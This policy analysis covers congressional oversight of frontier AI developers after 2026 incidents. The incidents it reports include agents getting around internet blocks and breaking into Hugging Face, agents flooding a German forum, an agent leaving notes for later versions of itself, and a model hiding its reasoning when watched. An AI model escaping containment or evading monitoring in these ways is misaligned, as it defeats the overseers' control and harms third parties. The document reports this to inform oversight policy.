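On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted by Protect Democracy). Officials presented it to AI companies at a closed meeting the next day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

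Nobody has published a full list of participants. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. A White House official spoke of "many more" industry partners than the three that edited the draft.

Mitchell reported that open-weight models are exempt for now, though officials told companies they might include them later. Anthropic recalled Fable 5 after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. A check before release would therefore arguably be more useful for these models than for the ones the framework covers.

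Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. Some people at the companies told Mitchell that they had received little guidance on how the process would work, while others attributed this to the process still evolving. National security is a good reason to withhold the benchmark and perhaps the technical thresholds. The document's unfinished state is a weaker reason, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them, and a draft complete enough for the largest developers to help edit is complete enough for others to read.

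### The senators' questions

On August 3, the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators sent a letter to six senior officials (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The senators supported "serious, technically informed action" against misuse of advanced models and against models that act contrary to their makers' intentions. They wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law. In the meantime, they asked the officials to answer nine questions within 30 days.

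Most of the questions concern how officials make decisions. The senators asked what standards the government uses to decide that a model is a security risk, which laws it relies on, and which agencies and officials decide. They also asked how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an ability that makes a model too dangerous to release, and whether it would treat developers with comparable models alike. Other questions were what chance a company gets to present technical evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. Officials could answer nearly all of these questions without revealing developers' secrets or any test questions.

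There is weaker evidence on the last question, whether restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. The senators noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 directive, but share prices move for many reasons. They also noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from developers' own safeguards, although the senators suspected that the government had made developers overcautious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, but agreed that the administration's unpredictability made matters worse.

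The case for keeping the terms secret from Congress on security grounds is weaker because one of the signers, Sen. Mark R. Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members handle some of the government's most sensitive secrets (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators had also offered to accept a classified annex.

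Their deadline fell in early September. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had followed up by asking administration officials how far the industry had influenced it. The question was natural because three of the companies under review had edited the draft, while members of Congress, including Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the White House had blocked its release. Regulators routinely invite companies to comment on technical rules, and the comments can improve them, but normally other people can also see the draft and comment.

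### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had too few staff and resources to find and review the records. The group sued on September 1.

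The complaint argues that Congress cannot properly oversee "programs whose terms and asserted authority it has not been shown". It cites GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July for companies and agencies to share newly found software flaws. The complaint contends that the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share such information. That protection was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it, and a senior official had conceded that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The administration had not published the program's terms, yet it needed Congress to extend the protection.

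Outside court, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the President on September 9 to release the framework, according to Semafor. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

In September, the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit, and the group narrowed its request. On October 30, officials still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. They sent a letter and an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which examined every index entry, reports that the search found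 30 records totaling 60 pages, all of which the government withheld.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security secrets. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the government cites the 2015 law that GOLD EAGLE depends on as that statute. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the President.

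The messages in the index begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers for early access before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft order, written nine days before the President signed the final one. The index lists no record that sets out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

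The government claimed Exemption 1 for the framework, but that exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the White House official had told reporters on August 3 that the framework was unclassified. Unless someone classified it afterwards or the official was wrong, the exemption does not apply. A judge could decide, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by November 6.

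#### Why the refusal does not bind Congress

The October 30 letter settles, for now, what a member of the public can obtain. FOIA provides that agencies may not use it to withhold information from Congress, so the letter does not settle the question for a committee. The exemptions can still indicate the arguments officials might make to a committee, and some of those arguments are much stronger than others.

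Classification affects how a committee reads a document more than whether it may read it, since several committees receive classified briefings. Business secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold documents from Congress, because courts have repeatedly allowed agencies to give it trade secrets. The 2015 statute might restrict what agencies can share with Congress, but officials would have to find that restriction in its text, because a ban on public disclosure does not usually cover Congress.

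Exemption 5 overlaps with executive privilege, a constitutional claim that a President can make against Congress as well as the public. It could plausibly protect the May draft, which includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's lawyers. It is less likely to protect the finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate records request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". It would also be awkward for officials to call the framework internal deliberation after showing it to several of the companies it covers.

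A committee could request the framework by name and date, making a subpoena narrow and hard to dismiss as a speculative search. The senators who sent the August and October letters were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas, but their party can from January.

### CAISSI's independence from the White House

Congress can rely on an agency's findings only if it has some confidence that the agency reports them. At some point before August, CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

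These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on November 8. It also reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, but an earlier report supports their account. On October 12 Reuters relayed an account in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help run the centre.

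The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. A White House official had earlier told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

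That motive is reasonable, and some people think closeness to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics worry that officials might soften or suppress a finding to please the industry. Neither report describes a case of this, but the critics' concern is that the arrangement allows it. The reporting line is informal, so there is no published rule on who may edit a test result, and now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with.

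Executive branch officials might use review for political ends, just as a committee chair might use companies' records for partisan ends. Protect Democracy's Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that refused to drop limits on the use of their technology. The James Madison Institute, which has very different politics, warned against "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". Officials who can delay a product worth billions have at least as much leverage over a company as a committee chair with a subpoena.

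### What would show that executive review is enough

Congress could leave most of the fact-finding to an agency if it had evidence that the agency did it well. The easiest evidence to obtain is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. A committee's staff could read it in less than an hour and see whether it covers models that developers use only internally and what happens after a bad result.

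Members would also want to know how many models the government examined, for how long, and how many of comparable ability were released without a review. These figures would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. Figures on results are harder to interpret. If reviewers never ask for a change, the models may be safe or the reviewers may not be looking hard enough. A better measure is how often someone finds a serious weakness in a model after it has passed, and whether the reviewers had tested for it.

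Evidence that agencies knew of incidents before the public did would be stronger still. In the companies' published accounts of the 2026 intrusions, the people who noticed that something was wrong were staff, contractors and one victim. If government records showed that an agency had learned of the OpenAI agents' internet access in May, or of the alert on July 5, before the public announcement on July 21, members would have grounds to think the executive branch sees more than they do. If no one told any agency, testing before release has not been a substitute for reporting incidents, and Congress would have to require the reports separately. The August 10 letters asked the companies how many such events they had reported to government, so either the companies or the executive branch could supply the answer.

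Independence needs written rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes one proposal, which would add independent assessment to the order's process and publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Congress could go further and ask for the testers' findings as they wrote them, with any White House changes marked. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute, which is also a government body that handles dangerous models, published an account of how its own test had gone wrong, including its failure to reconsider an outdated decision about safeguards. An American centre would be much easier to rely on if it could send Congress a similar report about itself without first clearing it with the officials whose decisions it describes.

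## Do voluntary answers tell Congress enough?

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress mostly sought information about dangerous AI agents by letter. A company can decline to answer a letter, so the replies are some evidence of whether Congress needs to use its power to compel answers. Judging by what has become public, OpenAI and Anthropic told members a fair amount about incidents the companies had already disclosed, but much less about how often such incidents happened or who inside the companies had foreseen them.

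### The December 2025 letters

The first request about an autonomous cyberattack went to a government official rather than a developer. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign in which hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, used its coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human involvement. On December 2, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to ask when the company had notified the government (Office of Sen. Hassan, 2025). Anthropic could presumably have answered that question briefly itself. The senators instead gave Cairncross until January 9 to reply, almost four months after the attack.

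Two weeks later four senators, two from each party, wrote to eight AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, 2025) describes their main concern as chatbots that had encouraged self-harm among children. The senators asked for commitments to "timely, consistent disclosures" around model releases, which a company could meet by publishing more, without telling Congress anything separately. They also wanted companies to keep publishing developments that affected security. OpenAI already had this request when its agents first got around its block on internet access in May 2026, but it did not publish that date until late August. The request set no deadline for reporting an incident, so a company could have agreed to it and still taken three months.

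### The August 10 letters and the replies

The letters that Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and other House Democrats sent on August 10 were much more specific. The letter to OpenAI had 23 numbered questions with another 33 lettered parts. They ranged from when the agents reached the internet to whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself. The members gave both companies two weeks and asked them to publish the logs.

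Both companies replied, though neither had to. Anthropic replied on August 24, the day of the deadline. OpenAI replied a week late, on August 31, according to Casar, although The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the reply to September 2.

OpenAI wrote mostly about what it was fixing. It told the members that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also said it would monitor more closely which tools its models used and what steps they took, and that it had made it harder for the models to reach the internet during safety tests. On the intrusion itself, it referred the members to its conference talk and blog post, the METR and Redwood Research review, and technical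 reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Little of this was new, and The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in public. For the time being, an automated alert called in staff, who paused the activity themselves if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Anthropic was frank about at least one embarrassing detail. It wrote, in a passage that Casar quoted back to the company, that Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if the environment was real, then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also described follow-up experiments on what its models had believed, but gave few of the results.

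On September 2 Casar told both companies that their answers were insufficient and gave them until September 15 to provide complete ones. He said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, and his letter to OpenAI listed nine groups of questions still open. The table covers the ones that matter most for oversight.

| What the members asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the logs | Did not provide them; pointed to published reports | Did not provide them |
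| Number of times in the past year that models in internal use went outside their permitted limits | Left open | Left open |
| Cases in which monitoring had been disconnected during tests | Left open; had neither confirmed nor denied press reports of such cases | Unclear; Casar did not raise it again |
| What the company had reported to government | Named no agency | Left open for the past year's events |
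| A commitment to continuing disclosure to Congress | Not asked | Unclear; Casar did not raise it again |

Most of these entries rest on Casar's follow-up letters. Casar was looking for gaps and had no reason to list the questions the companies had answered well. If he did not repeat a question, the company may have answered it, or he may have decided other points mattered more.

Casar's follow-up to Anthropic also contained new questions, some of which he could ask only because OpenAI had published its technical report a week earlier. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its teams noticed unauthorised activity in May, so Casar asked Anthropic again whether anyone there or at its contractor Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for checking the network logs. He also asked whether Anthropic would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, and by what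 date.

### The companies' side

Neither Casar nor Reuters reported why OpenAI withheld the logs, but it may have had good reasons. The members had asked for public release, which would have exposed attack methods and other companies' data. A developer could reasonably refuse that and still be willing to let committee staff read the logs confidentially. OpenAI had just shown many of its transcripts to outside investigators. Its refusal to publish the logs is therefore weak evidence about what it would show Congress in confidence.

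Some of the other questions were hard to answer well in two weeks because both companies were still investigating. Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents turned out to be partly wrong, and a more confident reply to the members on August 24 might have repeated the mistake. A week after that reply, on August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it did "not believe these incidents represent operational issues alone". It later published results from its reruns, part of what Casar had complained was missing.

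At least one of the members' questions had no good answer. They asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" an incident like this never happened again, and Casar criticised both for their silence. Anthropic's newer models still took severely harmful actions in some of its later tests, so it could hardly have given that guarantee honestly.

OpenAI's position seems to be that it answered Congress by publishing a report. When senators sent further requests in September, its spokesperson Nate Evans responded that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). This position has some merit, because outside experts can check a public report but not a private briefing, and much of the case against OpenAI's handling of the incident is based on dates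 in its own report.

But a company that publishes a report answers only the questions it chose to investigate. OpenAI's report covers one chain of events in detail. The members had also asked how often its models went outside their limits over a year, including in ordinary internal use, and a timeline of the Hugging Face attack does not answer that. Perhaps neither company had such a count. If so, each could have told the members, who had ended both letters by asking what the company still did not know. A developer's admission that it doesn't count these events would have been one of the most useful facts Congress could get, because it would directly suggest a rule requiring developers to count them.

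### Whether the missing answers mattered

Some of what the companies left out later proved important. The hard part is telling what they knew when they replied.

In his follow-up, Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, a question he considered only partly answered. The company found a fourth in August, though it isn't clear whether it did so before August 24. If it found the incident later, Anthropic had nothing to conceal, but it could still have warned the members that its search might be incomplete.

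The evidence on OpenAI is more troubling. In a footnote to its reply, the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in which its models had reached the internet, but according to Casar it declined to describe these activities or say how many there were. A week later, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum. Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI that they had left nearly 20,000 posts there. The researchers who found the posts suggested that the company had known by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If they were right, OpenAI knew about the episode when it replied to Congress and mentioned it, at most, in a vague footnote.

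OpenAI's omission of early warnings from its reply is the best evidence that letters are not enough. The members had asked directly whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that it was at risk of such an incident. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again. They cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and said OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August 31 reply. Constantin recounts that the employees complained that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

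OpenAI might argue that a complaint about monitoring is different from a warning that agents would break into another company. That would be a narrow reading of the question, and a reader of the reply would not have known that OpenAI had adopted it. The members learned of the warnings from a newspaper and sent OpenAI 11 more sets of questions, with a deadline of November 13. They compared the press report with the August 31 reply, not with anything later, which suggests that OpenAI had not sent Casar a fuller account by his September 15 deadline, or at least not one that dealt with the warnings.

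Legal compulsion would have helped Congress learn about the wiki forum and the employees' warnings, if OpenAI knew of them as reported, but not about incidents the company had yet to notice, such as some of those it disclosed in October.

### Briefings and other private contact

Members also approached OpenAI privately, but there is little public record of these contacts. After OpenAI's first announcement in July, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken with its staff. *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relayed his statement from a Reuters story. Warner did not describe what the staff told him.

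On July 31 Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested a briefing. In their letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they raised OpenAI's failure to detect and stop the activity in real time. They also worried that the safeguards on AI models can keep defenders from using the models to investigate an attack. Their tone was friendlier than in Casar's letters, and they wrote that they looked forward to working with industry. They asked for no documents and set no deadline.

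This was arguably the request most likely to get a frank response. It came from both parties and from a subcommittee with authority over the subject, and OpenAI could have answered without putting anything in writing. Neither the subcommittee nor the company seems to have announced whether the briefing took place. If it did, Ogles and Ramirez may know the answers to several questions in the table, but other members and outside experts would have no way to check what OpenAI told them.

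Members can also get private briefings from people outside the developer. Bernie Sanders arranged one for senators on September 16, where a researcher who had investigated the intrusion was due to speak. Such an investigator can speak more freely about the company than its own staff, but knows only what the company chose to show.

### Blumenthal's and Hawley's letters

On September 9, two senators from different parties wrote separately to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both had read the company's technical report and wanted information it had left out.

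Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI seven questions with a deadline of September 24. He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. This was at least the third time in a month that a member of Congress had asked OpenAI for some version of that list. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood Research anything they requested, when its board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of that committee's recommendations. Questions like these could be answered only from internal records or by people who were present.

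When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones and showed signs of concealing its thinking when it detected that it was being watched. Blumenthal also asked what the company had done to find out whether changes in the model's design would affect the record of its agents' reasoning. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, its logs will be less useful to Congress, even if the company is willing to share them.

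Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees disaster management, went further and opened an investigation. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over a wide range of documents about the incident and its internal policies, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after staff had seen agents misbehave, and objected that it had "redacted many important details" from its report. He also asked for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

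Those are the right records to ask for. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that OpenAI had already published a detailed timeline of its own failures. It was still unclear why OpenAI restarted the tests in July, who authorised that, and whether anyone had passed on what the team saw in May. A technical report can leave these matters out without looking incomplete, because they concern people's decisions rather than the models' behaviour.

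Hawley was also in a stronger position than Casar because his party controlled the Senate. His letter was not a subpoena, but OpenAI had to consider that a poor answer might lead the chair of his full committee to issue one.

Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, one day before his deadline. Since then, neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published a reply to the 16 questions, and he does not appear to have obtained a subpoena. OpenAI may have answered privately, or the two sides may still be negotiating. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so the investigation may end then unless his successor continues it.

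An earlier inquiry by Hawley suggests how such negotiations can go. In August 2025 he asked Meta for every draft of an internal rulebook, more than 200 pages long, on what its chatbots could say to children. Meta missed the September 19 deadline, according to Reportify's *Meta just missed a senator's deadline for submitting records*. After a hearing, he sent document demands to more companies, including OpenAI. He also offered to let them negotiate a confidentiality agreement with his staff for proprietary material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The missed deadline may reflect delay more than refusal, so the case does not prove that companies ignore committee chairs. It does show that a chair can request sensitive records without asking for their publication, which Casar and his colleagues did not do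 with the logs.

### A state subpoena on the same incident

Congress had sent letters, but in August Alabama's attorney general used the state's consumer protection law to order OpenAI to produce records about the Hugging Face intrusion. Gizmodo (2026) reported that OpenAI had until September 14 to comply.

Several of the 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, overlap with the questions in the August 10 letters. Like Casar and his colleagues, the state asked about other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models and about reports that an agent had left notes for later versions of itself. It also told the company to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the related documents. An honest response to that request would have to include the two employees' warnings,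 if they happened as reported.

The instructions attached to the subpoena are at least as important as the requests. OpenAI must respond to each request separately and state when it has no relevant records. If it withholds a document as privileged, it must list the author, recipients, date and legal basis. It must preserve everything relevant, add new material as it finds it, and have the people who compiled the response sign an affidavit of compliance. Casar had none of these requirements to rely on, so he had to compare OpenAI's reply with his own list of questions to find out what it had skipped. He could not tell whether the company had no answer to those questions or did not want to give one.

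Much of this does not depend on legal force. A member of Congress could use the same format in an ordinary letter and ask the company to mark each question as answered, declined or unknown, and to explain any refusal. The company could ignore the format, but its evasions would then be easier to see. Casar's questions often combined several requests, which made it easy to give a partial answer. The request about continuing disclosure, for example, followed three others in the same paragraph.

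The subpoena is also broader than a request from Congress should be. Alabama demanded "all Documents" relating to the intrusion or to the tests that led to it, which could include many thousands of irrelevant files. Such a demand gives a company's lawyers an obvious reason to object and makes the important records harder to find. OpenAI's response is not public, so it is too early to know whether Alabama got more information by subpoena than Congress received.

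### What a committee might learn in private

These exchanges are too few and too unusual to support a general conclusion about voluntary disclosure. They involve two companies over a few months, and most of the senders could not issue a subpoena. The companies could also expect their answers to become public, and Casar's office did post both replies online. A lawyer drafting a public letter will leave out much that an engineer might explain to committee staff in a private briefing, which outsiders cannot observe.

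Private answers could be better or worse than public ones. A company can admit uncertainty in private without alarming investors, but it can also be vague without outside researchers noticing. The German forum became known because people outside both OpenAI and Congress investigated.

Companies that cooperate voluntarily also choose whom they cooperate with. On September 9, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to METR. The same day, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but Congress could not plan its oversight around access that a company can grant to one reviewer and refuse to another.

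On the day that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, arguing that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI's proposals included compulsory written notice when a model gets around security controls. These proposals are a significant concession, but they concern rules for the whole industry, not subpoenas to one company. A developer that discloses a failure alone may lose customers to rivals that keep quiet about theirs. It loses less if everyone has to report, so a company might sincerely support a general duty to disclose while telling any individual member of Congress who asks as little as possible.

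A committee with subpoena power could find out within a few months whether private requests are enough. In early 2027 it could ask both companies, in confidence, for the past year's count of boundary violations, any cases in which monitoring was disconnected, the dates of internal warnings, and a list of what they had reported to government. Its staff could read, under supervision, the logs of the few most serious runs. Whatever the companies answered, the committee would then subpoena the underlying records on one or two of these points and compare them with the answers.

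If the records added little, the committee could rely mostly on requests and keep subpoenas for exceptional cases. If they contained warnings or incidents that a company had known about and left out, Congress would have good evidence that it needs to compel disclosure. The records might also show that the company had never counted its models' violations, in which case a stronger demand would not help and Congress would need to require counting by law. Alabama could provide part of the answer sooner if OpenAI complied with the subpoena and the state publishes what it received, because anyone could then check those documents against OpenAI's August 31 letter to Congress.

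## Employees as a source of information for Congress

House Democrats learned from a newspaper that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The employees could have gone to Congress themselves, but they would have risked their jobs, and it is doubtful that federal law would have protected them.

Staff can supply facts that companies leave out. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described a 2022 test in India in which Microsoft's search engine Bing used GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. They wrote that Microsoft at first denied the test had taken place, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

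An insider can also influence members of Congress without revealing any secret. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report that in September 2026 three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. Employees who want to keep their jobs, unlike that researcher, need legal protection.

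### What federal law protects now

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, so an employee's protection depends on what they report, whom they report it to, and the employer's industry.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a member or committee of Congress about suspected shareholder fraud and some other frauds. An employee could rely on it to report that such a company had lied to investors about its models' safety, but not to report only that a model is dangerous.

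A law on federal contractors goes further by letting their employees tell a member of Congress or a committee's representative about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Leading AI developers have sold their models to the government, so some of their staff could perhaps use this law. It is less clear whether it covers a danger unrelated to the company's federal work, such as a badly sealed test environment.

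*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with the Hugging Face intrusion. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the escape and told a government body, because most protections for private-sector workers cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception. Similarly, federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confide a secret to an official only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law.

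This is a serious problem for early warnings because a developer that tests a hacking agent in a poorly isolated environment may break no law until the agent gets into someone else's computer. By then, it is too late for a warning to prevent the break-in.

### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's agreements

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his vested (already earned) equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested equity and released most of them from such promises.

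In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in an open letter for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

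Congress became involved in July, after anonymous OpenAI employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Five senators asked Altman about agreements that might stop staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In their letter, posted by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they also asked, "Have OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity practices?" Two years later, Casar and colleagues asked OpenAI a similar question.

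The dispute changed OpenAI's exit agreements but not federal law. A company could still dismiss an employee for telling Congress about a danger that involved no illegal conduct, even if it had never asked the employee to sign anything.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators from both parties. Coons's office argued in a press release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), that companies' agreements discouraged staff from making disclosures "to the federal government, including Congress". In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the industry.

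The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects them when they report either of the following:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system;
- an "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

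The person need only reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. They may report it to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General, or "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". The words "any Member" would especially help the minority party, because an employee could safely give its members information that those members have no power to demand.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not reached a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's, could waive these rights, and a company could not force the dispute into private arbitration first.

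The rules on proof may matter as much as the remedies. Sayidali et al. mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute. The bill uses the same test that Congress uses for airline workers. Employees must show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them without the report.

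The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But on July 23 the Senate withdrew the motion to take up its version, as BillTrack50 records, and the amendment does not appear to have had a vote. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the version their committee had approved and the one the House had passed. Grassley and Coons's language would become law through this bill only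 if the negotiators added it. The separate whistleblower bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, but several of its Democratic sponsors will then be in the majority and could reintroduce it.

### California's SB 53

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, already protects whistleblowers at AI developers through SB 53, its 2025 AI safety act. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

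California's AI law protects fewer people than Grassley's bill would. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who noticed strange traffic from a test might not be protected. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

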